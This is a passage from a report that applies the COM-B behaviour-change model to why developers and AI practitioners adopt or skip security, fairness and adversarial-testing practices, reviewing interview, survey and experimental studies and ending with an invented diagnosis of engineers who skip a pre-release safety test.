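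The second change is harmless, but the first causes a problem. Both kinds of skill are mainly mental, so they already belonged under psychological capability. After moving them out, the researchers used psychological capability for knowledge, confidence and awareness of what could go wrong, but the TDF counts confidence and expected consequences as reflective motivation. The classification affects which interventions the Behaviour Change Wheel offers. For a developer who underestimates the danger of an attack, the wheel's matrix includes persuasion if the problem is classed as reflective motivation, but not if it is classed as psychological capability.

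### What nearly everyone mentioned

All 28 interviewees talked about how other people treat security and about non-technical skills. The organisation's role in promoting or requiring security and the effort that security takes each came up in all but one interview. An engineer at a video game company said they would never take security seriously if nobody else did. A course on common vulnerabilities would not change colleagues' indifference, and it would do little about a manager who wants features first.

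The counts partly reflect the questions asked, as in the Ontario study of pre-operative tests. The interviewers asked how far people's own security habits affected adoption in their organisation or professional network, and all 28 interviewees discussed their colleagues. They also asked how confident people felt, and 25 mentioned confidence in their technical abilities.

The wording of the drivers also makes opportunity look more important. As Larios-Vargas and colleagues describe them, 22 of the 33 drivers involve opportunity, 18 involve motivation and nine involve capability, with some counted more than once. But many drivers describe something that an organisation could provide. For example, "providing security education" counts as technical opportunity, although it addresses developers' lack of knowledge.

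Engineers and specialists did not always notice the same barriers. Six engineers complained that security tools were hard to use or inaccurate, and one said they raised false alarms. None of the nine security specialists brought this up. If specialists choose the tools, they may not realise why developers ignore the warnings.

The study has two larger limits. Its target behaviour, "software security practices", is too broad, covering everything from reviewing code to patching a server. The use of clinical guidelines in the survey of junior doctors was too broad in the same way. The researchers also did not measure who had adopted which practice, so the study cannot show which drivers distinguish developers who write secure code from those who do not.

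COM-B seems to have helped more in organising the findings than in producing them. When Larios-Vargas and colleagues compared their list of 33 drivers with 15 earlier papers, they found 30 of the drivers in those papers. The three new ones were the attitude to security in a developer's industry, the limits that required tools place on developers' freedom, and the use of security work as a way to learn.

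They suggest that organisations find out which drivers apply to them and then use the Behaviour Change Wheel to choose interventions, but they did not test this. A test is necessary because reminders such as checklists, which eighteen of their interviewees raised, may not help. In a code review experiment they cite, developers with a tailored security checklist found no more vulnerabilities than developers who were simply told to look for them.

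### Four sources on AI practitioners

The main sources on AI practitioners did not use COM-B, so the sorting below under capability, opportunity and motivation is this report's. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers studies published up to August 2025, grouped their findings by theme.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who set a product team's priorities and coordinate its work. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management in several countries about using generative AI responsibly. They drew on research on "decoupling", in which an organisation's daily practice departs from its stated policies.

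Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners about fairness toolkits, which measure or reduce bias in machine-learning models. They used UTAUT2, a model of why people accept new technology. De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed eight machine-learning engineers and surveyed 203 practitioners. They defined sustainability to include fairness and privacy as well as energy use and cost.

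### Capability: awareness without understanding

Many practitioners have heard of responsible AI but do not know how to do it. Deng and colleagues found this in more than 120 papers, some of them about people whose job includes responsible AI. In several studies, practitioners could not explain how measures of fairness differed.

This can lead people to use a technique badly. In one study in the review, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. That often fails, because a model can infer sex from other details, such as occupation. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A manager who only counted how many teams used the toolkit would have recorded both as successes.

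Generative AI makes this harder, because a system that can write about anything can be unfair in many ways. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that many people do not know what to test, why, or how to think about the risk. In the survey, 39% of respondents named lack of training as a challenge.

An even larger share, 77%, said it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like. However, 27% ticked "none" when asked about challenges, and the two figures add up to 104%. Either some people gave contradictory answers or the paper mislabelled a category, so the 77% is only a rough guide.

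### Opportunity: time, staff and backing

More than 120 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues also mention a lack of organisational support. People working on responsible AI often have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams set, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Start-ups tend to have the least time and money to spare. Over 100 papers report that the available guidance is too abstract to apply to a particular system or stage of development.

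These counts are of papers, not practitioners, so a barrier that appears in 120 papers is clearly common but may not be the one that most often stops people from acting.

In a survey by Smith and colleagues, about 80% of respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice.

| Practice | Respondents who had adopted it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
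| Asking about the limitations of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

The 80% figure is generous because it counts people who had only attended a course. Smith and colleagues point out that one person can protect private data or ask questions about a model without much help, but audits and adversarial tests usually need a team, tools and management support.

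The 14.2% for adversarial testing is 43 people. Some of the other 86% may not have been expected to do such tests. The survey was open to people who only used generative AI in their own work, and in companies that build AI products the engineers may do the testing.

Adversarial testing also had the strongest link with company policy. Respondents whose organisation had a policy on responsible generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of having done it. The abstract's phrase "up to fourteen times more likely" treats odds as probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43% of people with one did, less than nine times the rate.

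The link also does not show that writing a policy leads to more testing, because a company that already takes safety seriously may both write policies and pay for tests. The estimate is likely to be imprecise too, since only 43 people reported such tests.

There is little research on safety evaluation or red teaming as part of an engineer's daily work. Deng and colleagues note that most studies in their review concern older predictive systems, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their review did find that teams that wanted to involve users in red teaming were often unsure what procedure to follow, who had to approve it and what safeguards they needed. An engineer on such a team may know how to attack a model without knowing whether she is allowed to involve users.

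### Motivation: usefulness, habit and promotion

Voria and colleagues found that practitioners were more likely to intend to use a fairness toolkit if they expected it to help them in their work. Expected usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47, where 0 means no association. Ease of use and enjoyment had no clear association with intention. In COM-B terms, expected usefulness belongs to reflective motivation.

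Habit, which is part of automatic motivation, was the strongest predictor of actual use. The paper gives the coefficient for habit as 0.54, although the other numbers in the same row imply about 0.45. Intention was a much weaker predictor, at 0.16. As in the studies of exercise, though, people who already do something frequently will report a habit, so the result offers little guidance on how to get someone to start.

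Practices that also help the business seem to spread more easily. In the survey by De Martino and colleagues, 67% of practitioners said their teams optimised processor use to save energy, which usually saves money too, while only 25% measured or addressed fairness. All eight interviewees wanted to reduce energy use and training time, which also lowers costs. Fairness testing takes time and rarely produces an immediate saving.

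In the same survey, 84 respondents said they had used Microsoft's fairness toolkit, but only 51 said they had measured or addressed fairness in their models. Some may have tried the toolkit without using it on a real project, which would be a gap between awareness and practice. Others may have claimed to know a tool they had only heard of, which would make such answers unreliable.

Rewards at work can discourage people from using safety techniques. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on releasing products, so anyone who delayed a release could lose out. In some studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said their coworkers avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with more resources.

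### Different reasons for skipping the same test

Three engineers might release a model without testing it for bias. The first has never heard of such tests, the second thinks they do not apply to her model, and the third wants to run them but has no time or support.

Engineers like the first are probably becoming rarer, at least when it comes to fairness. Many participants in studies from before 2022 had never heard of fairness toolkits, but Deng and colleagues found that more recent participants often already used them. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Many people may still be unfamiliar with newer techniques.

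The second engineer resembles the data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that her project had no responsible AI concerns. In the security study, 19 of the 28 interviewees talked about how a system's characteristics affect whether developers see a need for security. A developer of embedded systems said that their team did not care about the security of its code because security belonged at a higher level. Another thought that code with no outside input needed no checking.

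Engineers who think their system doesn't need a technique are sometimes right. For example, a program that accepts no input gives attackers fewer ways in. An engineer's confidence doesn't show whether the exemption is justified, so someone who understands both the technique and the system has to judge. If it isn't justified, explaining the technique again is unlikely to help, because the engineer already knows it. An example from a similar system may work better. One interviewee's organisation reviewed its security settings after attackers broke into comparable organisations, and researchers have tried telling data scientists stories of past failures.

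The third engineer needs neither an explanation nor an example. Practitioners in several studies said they would have examined their systems more deeply with more time. More persuasion could even add to their frustration without giving them any means to act.

Some people also skip a test because they assume that somebody else has done it. A product manager at a company with many review teams told Smith et al. that he trusted his colleagues to have already approved the tools. Larios-Vargas et al. report that developers often leave security to a specialist once the team has one. These people may agree that the system needs testing, so the first step is to decide whether the engineer or the team lead is responsible for it.

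None of these studies shows how common each reason is. The product managers could tick several challenges, and many evidently did. One person can also have several reasons, one after another. An engineer might learn about a test, then realize that her model needs it, and only then discover that the schedule leaves no time for it.

### Does "opportunity" explain anything?

Many of these findings suggest that the main causes lie above the level of the individual. If an engineer has no time for adversarial tests, COM-B classifies the problem as a lack of physical opportunity. A critic could reply that this only names the problem. The engineer has no time because her company is trying to release its model before a competitor does, and COM-B has no component for competition between companies.

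The reasons why engineers do not act can lie several levels above them. Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics specialists thought these managers decided what a team would do. The managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards set by senior leaders. An engineer may therefore be waiting for a product manager who is waiting for an executive, and the executive might in turn point to investors or competitors.

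Voria and colleagues provide the main evidence against this view. In their survey, neither organisational support nor the opinions of people who matter to the practitioner had a statistically significant link with intending to use a fairness toolkit, and organisational support had no significant link with actual use either. They conclude that practitioners adopt the toolkits largely on their own initiative.

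That conclusion goes too far, because the coefficient for organisational support and actual use was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.20. This is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect larger than the 0.16 for intention. The researchers had also favoured people who already knew about fairness toolkits at work, so they probably missed many whose employers had never given them the chance. If a supportive employer helps people form a habit, including habit as a separate predictor would also hide part of the employer's influence.

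A better defence of COM-B is that an investigator can apply it to people other than engineers, such as the executive who sets the release date. She may not know how long the tests take, or the board may reward her only for growth. "The head of product adds three days for adversarial tests to every release plan" is as clear a target behaviour as anything an engineer might do. The critic is right about many studies that interview only engineers, but nothing in COM-B limits a study to them.

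This defence works less well for competition. Suppose two companies would each spend a month on safety tests if the other did the same, but neither will do so alone. An analyst using COM-B would find that either chief executive has a strong motive to release early, but would not learn from the model that this motive depends on what the other executive is expected to do, or that both might welcome a rule binding them equally. An analyst who suspects this kind of situation would do better to start with the methods of economists and political scientists, who study it directly.

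The evidence on regulation fits the idea that outside pressure matters. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities in the review by Deng and colleagues. It is also the area where practitioners most often mention existing law, especially the European Union's data protection regulation. Protecting privacy was the most common practice among the product managers, but it is also one of the least demanding, so the law may not be the only reason it is so common.

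Deng and colleagues warn that rules can also produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents to satisfy a regulator but makes the same decisions as before. A regulator who wants more adversarial testing would therefore need to ask what a company changed because of the results, as well as whether a report exists.

### SeCOM-B: adding the surroundings

SeCOM-B, a 2025 extension of COM-B, addresses this kind of objection by combining the model with a socio-ecological view of behaviour. Socio-ecological models, which are common in public health, place a person inside several layers of surroundings, typically from close relationships to organisations, communities and public policy. A child's diet, for instance, depends on what the parents cook, what the school serves, which shops are nearby and how the government taxes food.

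An engineer might say "I have no time for the adversarial tests" for any of several reasons, and the invented example below shows how this approach could tell them apart.

| Layer | Why there is no time | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | She leaves the tests until the last day | The engineer |
| Team | Nobody takes over her other work during testing | The team lead |
| Organisation | The company promotes people for fast releases | Senior managers |
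| Industry | A competitor is about to release a similar model | Companies acting together, or a regulator |
| Public policy | No law requires the tests | Legislators |

Under ordinary COM-B, most of these would count as physical opportunity, although the first looks more like a problem with planning. The Behaviour Change Wheel covers the higher layers through its policy categories, but mainly after an investigator has made a diagnosis and is looking for ways to deliver an intervention. In a socio-ecological version, the investigator has to consider each layer during the diagnosis, and is therefore less likely to look only at the engineer's schedule.

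Layers alone do not show which cause matters most or how one affects another. They also do not fit competition well, because two rival companies are in the same layer and neither surrounds the other. But a company could use them to make predictions it can check. If engineers skip the tests because promotions depend on fast releases, rewarding completed tests should lead to more testing. If the release date depends on a competitor's launch, the same reward will probably have little effect until someone can move the date.

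## Experiments that tried to change what data scientists and developers do

Practitioners often say they lack time for safety work. The experiments described here gave data scientists and software developers something easier to provide than extra time, such as a short text about bias, an audit tool or a one-line instruction.

### Twelve data scientists, a story and a tool

*Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) likens repairing biased algorithms to modifying cigarettes to prevent lung cancer without helping smokers quit. It proposes using COM-B and related tools to change what data scientists do. *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this.

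The researchers recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience, without mentioning that the study was about responsible practice. Each participant built two models in hour-long video sessions, at least a day apart, while the researchers watched their screen. One model predicted whether a loan applicant was a credit risk, and the other predicted people's income to help a state government allocate housing aid.

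In the first session, everyone worked without an intervention. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned six people to read a short story and six to use Aequitas, a free tool that runs in the notebook where data scientists write their code and checks models for bias. The story was a paragraph about discrimination added to the task instructions. For the loan task, it described lending as historically "riddled with biases" and gave a figure for how many women would have received unfair offers.

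The researchers gave one point for each of 12 responsible practices they saw. Five concern fairness directly, such as comparing subgroups in the data or auditing the finished model for bias. The other seven are ordinary good modelling practices, such as handling missing values or trying more than one type of model.

| Average result | Story group, first session | Story group, with story | Tool group, first session | Tool group, with tool |
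|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| People who audited for bias | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fairness ratio (1 = equal treatment) | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The fairness ratio is the rate at which a model's positive predictions are wrong for a disadvantaged group, divided by the rate for everyone else. The ratio was 2.45, so positive predictions were wrong almost two and a half times as often for the disadvantaged group.

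The increase in practices was statistically significant in both groups, as was the improvement in fairness with the tool. The story's effect on fairness was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with six people the study had only a 21% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The tool made the work significantly more demanding but did not make participants more frustrated.

Dong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that both interventions maintained accuracy. The data are too limited to support this, as they acknowledge later in the paper, and the three-point fall in accuracy with the tool could be real. The models were also poor, given that always predicting the more common answer is right at least 70% of the time in the standard versions of both datasets. Making a model fairer may reduce its accuracy more when the model works well.

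### What survives the design

Some of the improvement may come from repetition, because the session without an intervention always came first. By the second session, participants knew the format and had recently built a similar model. The gains on individual practices suggest that repetition mattered. The five fairness practices account for only 1.0 of the 2.8 points that the story group gained, and about 2.0 of the tool group's 4.5. Most of the rest came from practices such as comparing models and tuning settings, which people might do more of on a second attempt even without an intervention.

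Practice is less likely to explain the bias audits, since none of the 12 participants ran one in the first session and four of the six who read the story ran one in the second. But those six had also just learned what the researchers cared about, and the researchers were watching, which may have prompted the audits. A manager might be happy to get audits that way, but the story could have little effect on an engineer who has already seen it many times. The six audits in the tool group are weaker evidence, because using Aequitas counted as an audit.

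Comparing the tool group with the story group avoids the problem of order, because both worked without help first. Dong and colleagues did not test the difference between them, so the comparison here is a rough calculation from their figures. The tool group gained 1.7 more practices than the story group, but this could be chance (p about 0.07), and the tool group got one of its points automatically. On fairness, the tool group's ratio fell by 1.27 and the story group's by 0.40, a difference less likely to be chance (p about 0.03), though the tool group started from a worse ratio and had more room to improve. Even so, the best-supported finding is that experienced people produced fairer models with an audit tool than with a paragraph about bias.

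The study does little to explain its results. Participants rated how the story or tool had influenced their capability, engagement and motivation, from −2 to +2 with no neutral option. The researchers replaced "opportunity" with "engagement" because people in a pilot found the original word unclear. Engagement is much closer to motivation than to time or equipment, so participants did not rate opportunity.

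Everyone in both groups gave motivation the highest possible score. Dong and colleagues call the difference between motivation and capability in the story group significant, but they report a p-value of 0.0715, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure may be a misprint, because the method that reproduces their neighbouring p-values gives about 0.007 here. A correct p-value would not make the ratings much more informative, since people who have just read about discrimination may feel obliged to say that it motivated them.

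### Stories for people who think the subject does not apply

The loan story used a familiar example, discrimination against women. Nahar and colleagues suspected that such examples no longer affected the data scientists they had observed. If people associate unfairness with race and gender, they may assume that a project involving neither has no fairness problems.

The researchers therefore built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories" about harm that a participant's own project could cause. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift eventually breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

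Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as one about evaluating machine-learning models in general, to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. The 29 practitioners each listed possible harms from their own project, using questions from Microsoft's guide to assessing responsible AI. They did this first without stories, then again for a different fairness goal with two stories on screen. The researchers randomly assigned each person either sticky stories or plain ones, which a language model had written from a simple prompt. The averages imply that 16 people had sticky stories and 13 had plain ones.

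| Average per person | Plain group, no stories | Plain group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.3 | – | 1.4 |

People who read sticky stories spent significantly longer on the second task than people who read plain ones (twice as long), and added significantly more new categories of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, had said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and listed no harms in the first task, but after reading the stories conceded that a model could be biased towards code written in English. Among the five participants who already championed responsible AI, results did not differ substantially between the two kinds of story.

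The order of the tasks cannot explain the gap between sticky and plain stories, because everyone did the task without stories first. The count of harm categories is less convincing, because Nahar and colleagues built the sticky stories around a list of harm types drawn partly from the same classification they later used to sort participants' answers. A participant could therefore be credited with a new category just for writing down the harm in a story. Participants may also have spent extra time because they were reading carefully or puzzling over a far-fetched story.

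The larger limitation is that listing harms does not make a model safer. Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything at work, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three from the plain group, one reported no changes and two only intended to make some. These replies are encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer. The experiment shows that a well-chosen story can get sceptics to think about harm for a quarter of an hour, but it does not establish what they do afterwards.

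### Asking for security

A simpler approach is to tell people what they should do. Researchers in Germany have tested this for years using password storage, a task with a clear right answer. Anyone who steals unprotected passwords can use them immediately, so a developer should store only a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can easily reverse, and add random data called a salt so that identical passwords produce different hashes.

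In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to build a social network's registration system. They asked half the students to store users' passwords securely and told the other half only that the study was about the usability of programming tools.

Of the 20 students with the instruction, 14 tried to protect the passwords and 12 succeeded. Of the 20 without it, two tried and none succeeded. Eight of those 20 later said they had not known that hashing and salting were important. Others said that security was not part of the task or mattered less than getting the system to work.

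Half of each group used Spring, a programming framework with built-in functions for secure password storage that developers have to choose to use. With the instruction, seven of the ten Spring users stored passwords securely, compared with five of the ten who used a framework without those functions. Without the instruction, nobody using either framework did, so Spring making the job easier helped only people who had a reason to do it.

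The students were also poor judges of their own behaviour. Nine of those given the instruction said they would have protected the passwords without it, but only two of the 20 who were not given the instruction tried to. Engineers could be similarly optimistic if an interviewer asked whether they needed reminding.

Many students said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a real company. To check, Naiakshina, von Zezschwitz, Smith and colleagues posed as a client and hired freelance developers online. They hired 43, for either €100 or €200, according to The Register (2019). *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the freelancers were significantly less likely to store passwords securely unless told to, and that the higher fee made no difference to security. The fee did not depend on security, though, so the study did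 not test the effect of a bonus for secure code.

In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Of the 22 who were told to store the passwords securely, 15 did, compared with five of the 21 who were not told to.

### Asking when an AI assistant writes the code

Yardim and colleagues repeated the student experiment in 2023 with a second instruction, to use an AI assistant. The table shows how many of the 21 students submitted a system that hashed passwords.

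| | No security instruction | Security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about AI | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Instruction to use an AI assistant | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

This is close to what COM-B's gates would predict. Seven of the 10 students with the AI instruction got the system to store user data, compared with one of the other 11, so the assistants seem to have increased what students could do. The security instruction gave students a reason to use that ability on passwords. But with five or six students in each group, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

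In the screen recordings, one student got several suggestions from ChatGPT, including a secure hashing method, and adopted all of them except that one. Two others had trouble adding the library for a secure method, so they asked ChatGPT for something that needed no library and used a weaker method. Installing the library in advance might have been enough for those two, since motivation was not their problem.

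In 2024, Yardim and colleagues ran a larger version with 80 freelancers, 20 in each of the four groups. Security instructions again significantly improved the results, and also telling freelancers to use AI did not weaken the effect. When freelancers submitted readable passwords, the researchers sent the work back and asked for secure storage. By the end, 69 of the 80 used a hash. This step resembles a mandatory check before release, but the study had no comparison group without it, because every freelancer who submitted readable passwords had to revise the work.

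Warnings may be less effective. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave freelancers a rigged assistant that suggested an outdated hashing method. Of those who were warned about its insecure advice, 32% still accepted a weak method, which they wrongly believed was secure. They could not tell which code the warning applied to.

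In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues asked all 159 developers to pay attention to security, and gave them the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The security of the code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Newer assistants are much more capable and may protect passwords without being asked, so all these results could look different today. But users still have to know what to ask for when the safe choice is less standard than hashing a password.

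### What a reminder, a tool and a requirement change

These remedies act on different parts of COM-B, which helps to explain why some worked better together.

| Remedy | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder or story | A cue (physical opportunity) and a reason to act (reflective motivation) | Skill, time and equipment |
| Tool | Equipment (physical opportunity) and help with the difficult parts (psychological capability) | A reason to use it |
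| Requirement | Other people's expectations (social opportunity) and consequences (reflective motivation) | Skill, time and equipment |

Four of the six people who read a story about bias audited their models, but the group's models did not become clearly fairer. One would expect this if people wanted to reduce bias but lacked a quick way to do it. Nahar and colleagues mention a 2023 add-on for JupyterLab, a program many data scientists use, that prompts users to complete the ethics sections of a model's documentation. They caution that such prompts may increase action at first without changing habits.

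Aequitas did better, but Dong and colleagues had assigned participants to use it. Engineers who have the tool at work can choose not to use it, just as the students ignored Spring's security functions. The experiment shows what happens when people use an audit tool, but a team lead still has to get them to use it.

The password instruction falls between a reminder and a requirement, because it stated what the client wanted but no penalty for ignoring it. It was enough to get most of the students to try. The six who did not try said technical difficulties had stopped them. A stricter rule would not have removed those difficulties and might have encouraged people to do something that only looked secure.

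A mandatory check adds a consequence, but it can enforce only what it detects. Eight of the 80 freelancers ended up using Base64, an encoding that makes a password look scrambled although anyone can reverse it. A check that looked only for readable passwords would pass all eight. Similarly, a release system that checks only whether an audit file exists would accept an empty one.

Defaults work differently because the safe action happens unless someone prevents it. Naiakshina's 2018 paper cites a comparison of nine versions of the same web application, in which frameworks' automatic protections prevented many kinds of security flaw, though not insecure password storage. A company could similarly run a bias audit automatically before every release, so no engineer would have to remember to start it or find time to do so. Somebody would still need the skill to interpret the result and the authority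 to delay the release.

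## A worked diagnosis: engineers who know a safety test and do not run it

This case and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes language models for its customers, which means it trains existing models further on examples of a particular task. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, so the company has an adversarial test for harmful answers. The test takes most of a day because an engineer has to write attacks that suit the model's task and read the doubtful answers. The company has 12 engineers and three team leads, and each engineer releases a model about every three weeks. In the past six months, the engineers released 100 models and logged the test for 16 of them.

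The head of engineering's first idea is a workshop on adversarial testing.

### Two target behaviours

Spelled out with AACTT, the aim of testing models before release becomes two target behaviours:

- **Engineer:** after the last training run and before the release, the engineer who fine-tuned the model runs the adversarial test on the version that the customer will get, and logs the result.
- **Lead:** when drawing up a release plan, the team lead reserves a working day and a server for the test, and later approves the release only after reading the logged result.

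By reserving the day, the lead gives the engineer time and equipment, which are physical opportunity. By asking for the result, he shows her that somebody expects the test (social opportunity) and gives her a reason to run it (reflective motivation). One person's action makes the next person's possible, as in the hand-washing chain that Presseau and colleagues describe. The engineer sees the missing day as a fact about her workplace, but it is also something her lead did not do, and he will have his own reasons for not doing it.

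### What the engineers said

An interviewer from outside the teams talks to all 12 engineers, asking about their most recent release as well as the test in general.

| Finding | TDF domain | Engineers (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Can describe the test and how to start it | Knowledge | 11 |
| Had no free day between the last training run and the release | Environmental context and resources | 10 |
| Have never heard their lead ask for a result | Social influences | 9 |
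| Expect the test to find nothing in a model with a harmless task | Beliefs about consequences | 5 |
| Are unsure how to judge borderline answers | Skills | 4 |
| Got complaints when a failed test delayed a release | Reinforcement | 2 |

To rank the barriers, the interviewer asks the engineers what would have led them to run the test before the last release. Seven of the ten who had no free day say they would have used one for the test. Of the nine whose lead never asks about the test, only three think being asked would have been enough, since most of them had no time anyway. Lack of time comes first and leads not asking comes second. The belief that the test would find nothing comes third, because it could stop some engineers from using a free day for the test. Doubts about borderline answers come fourth, since an engineer can run the test and log the answers without settling every one.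 The complaints come last, though two bad experiences can put off colleagues who hear about them.

There are more formal ways to do this. Users of Unlocking Behaviour Change's *CACTIS Tool* rate 27 COM-B factors for room for improvement and strength of evidence, and the tool then assigns each factor a priority. In *A-I-D for cascades*, a project on prescribing in primary care, the lead investigator picked the most influential components from earlier interviews, and the team refined the choice at a consensus meeting. Both methods depend on judgement, but the company can also use its release records to estimate how much each barrier matters.

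### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

According to calendars and server records, 30 of the 100 releases had a free day and a free server, usually because the customer had postponed the launch. The one engineer who could not describe the test handled ten releases, so the engineers on the other 90 knew how to run it. Motivation is harder to measure. The engineers reviewed their past releases one by one and said that in 60 of them they would have put the test ahead of other work if they had had time, though that figure is probably too high.

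If the three conditions are independent, they all hold in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 16% of releases. The table shows how this share changes when one condition improves.

| Change | Calculation | Releases tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 16% |
| Every engineer knows the test | 1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Every engineer wants to run it | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 | 27% |
| 80% of releases have time and a server | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 43% |

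Raising a condition from *p* to 1 multiplies the result by 1/*p*, so the condition met least often offers the largest gain. The gain from each remedy also depends on which remedies came before it. Persuading every engineer would add 11 percentage points today, but 29 points once 80% of releases have time for the test.

The calculation agrees with the log, but this is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. If nobody had asked the engineers about motivation, the head of engineering could have estimated it by dividing the 16% in the log by 0.9 × 0.3, which gives about 60%. The model would then have matched the log even if the real barrier were something else.

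### Why independence is a simplification

In COM-B, opportunity also affects motivation, so engineers who get a free day may become more willing to run the test. Practice should also make borderline answers easier to judge. If both happen, 43% is too low.

Managers can also affect several conditions at once. *The New South Wales Allied Health Workplace Learning Study* suggests that management support influenced both health professionals' opportunity and their capability to learn at work. Similarly, a lead who reserves a day for the test might also ask an experienced engineer to help a new one. But strong motivation can coincide with little opportunity. Engineers may be most willing to test the riskiest models, which may also have the tightest deadlines.

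Some limits hold however the conditions overlap. If every engineer knew the test, the total would rise to at most 26, because only ten releases were handled by an engineer who did not know it. If 80 releases had time and a server, the total would be between 30 and 60. It would be at least 30 because the engineer knew the test and was willing to run it in at least 50 releases (90 + 60 − 100), and at most 20 of those could lack time or a server. It could not exceed 60 because the engineer was willing in only 60 releases.

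A more careful prediction is therefore 30% to 60%, with 43% as a middle estimate. Even 30% is better than perfect knowledge alone could achieve, if the three estimates are roughly right and motivation does not fall.

### What stops the leads

All three leads know the test, and adding a day to a plan takes them a minute. But two of them thought their engineers were already testing most models. All three said the head of product fixes the release date before they draw up the plan. Two said their last appraisal counted late releases and did not mention safety.

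In COM-B terms, two leads lack a piece of knowledge (psychological capability), all three lack control over the date (opportunity), and two have a reason to avoid delays (reflective motivation). Counts from only three people mean little, but each lead decides for about a third of the releases, so one unconvinced lead could cancel much of the benefit.

The missing knowledge is the easiest problem to fix, because someone can show the leads the log. Fixing the other two requires the head of product to accept plans that are a day longer and stop counting that day as lateness. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop AI agents, reports that they were less motivated to address risks when doing so competed with product goals or raised costs. It argues that attempts to increase their motivation work only when leaders treat reducing risk as equal to commercial goals. Smith and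 colleagues likewise say that delaying a product requires organisational incentives.

The head of product will face barriers too, and an investigator could keep tracing them up to the board. The investigator can reasonably stop at the first person who has the authority to make the change and agrees to make it. Here the head of product agrees to try the change for six months.

### Choosing a remedy, and rejecting the workshop

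The Behaviour Change Wheel's options for a lack of physical opportunity include environmental restructuring and restriction. The company could restructure the environment by adding a test day to the release plan template and having the system book a server automatically. A restriction would be a rule against giving the engineer other work on the test day.

The other barriers need different techniques. Each lead could get a monthly count of how many releases the team tested, which is feedback on behaviour. Engineers who expect the test to find nothing could see examples of models that looked harmless but failed it.

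The table screens three options against the APEASE criteria. It marks a criterion "unknown" where the company has no evidence, as *Supporting Occupational Physicians in the Implementation of Workers' Health Surveillance* did where the researchers found no relevant literature to support a judgement.

| Criterion | Half-day workshop | Reserved day and server | No release without a logged result |
|---|---|---|---|
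| Affordability | 48 hours of engineers' time | One day for each extra test slot | Cheap to set up, but delays could be costly |
| Practicability | Easy to arrange | Needs the head of product | Needs someone to enforce it |
| Effectiveness | At most 10 more tests per 100 releases | 14 to 44 more | Unknown if engineers have no time |
| Acceptability | Most engineers know the material | Engineers want it, but customers may wait longer | Engineers may resent a rule they have no time to follow |
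| Side effects | Managers may think they have solved the problem | Other work may creep into the day | Engineers may test only to satisfy the rule |
| Equity | Similar for every team | Helps the busiest teams most | Hardest on the busiest teams |

The workshop is the easiest option to arrange, but it addresses a condition that is already met in 90% of releases. It would also take up time the engineers lack. Twelve engineers spending four hours each is 48 hours, enough to run the test about six times. They might well understand the test better afterwards, much as the Australian GPs gave better answers to written cases after their workshops, but still not test many more models. The one engineer who does not know the test can learn it by sitting with a colleague. A workshop would make sense if engineers with a free day turned out to be unable to run the test.

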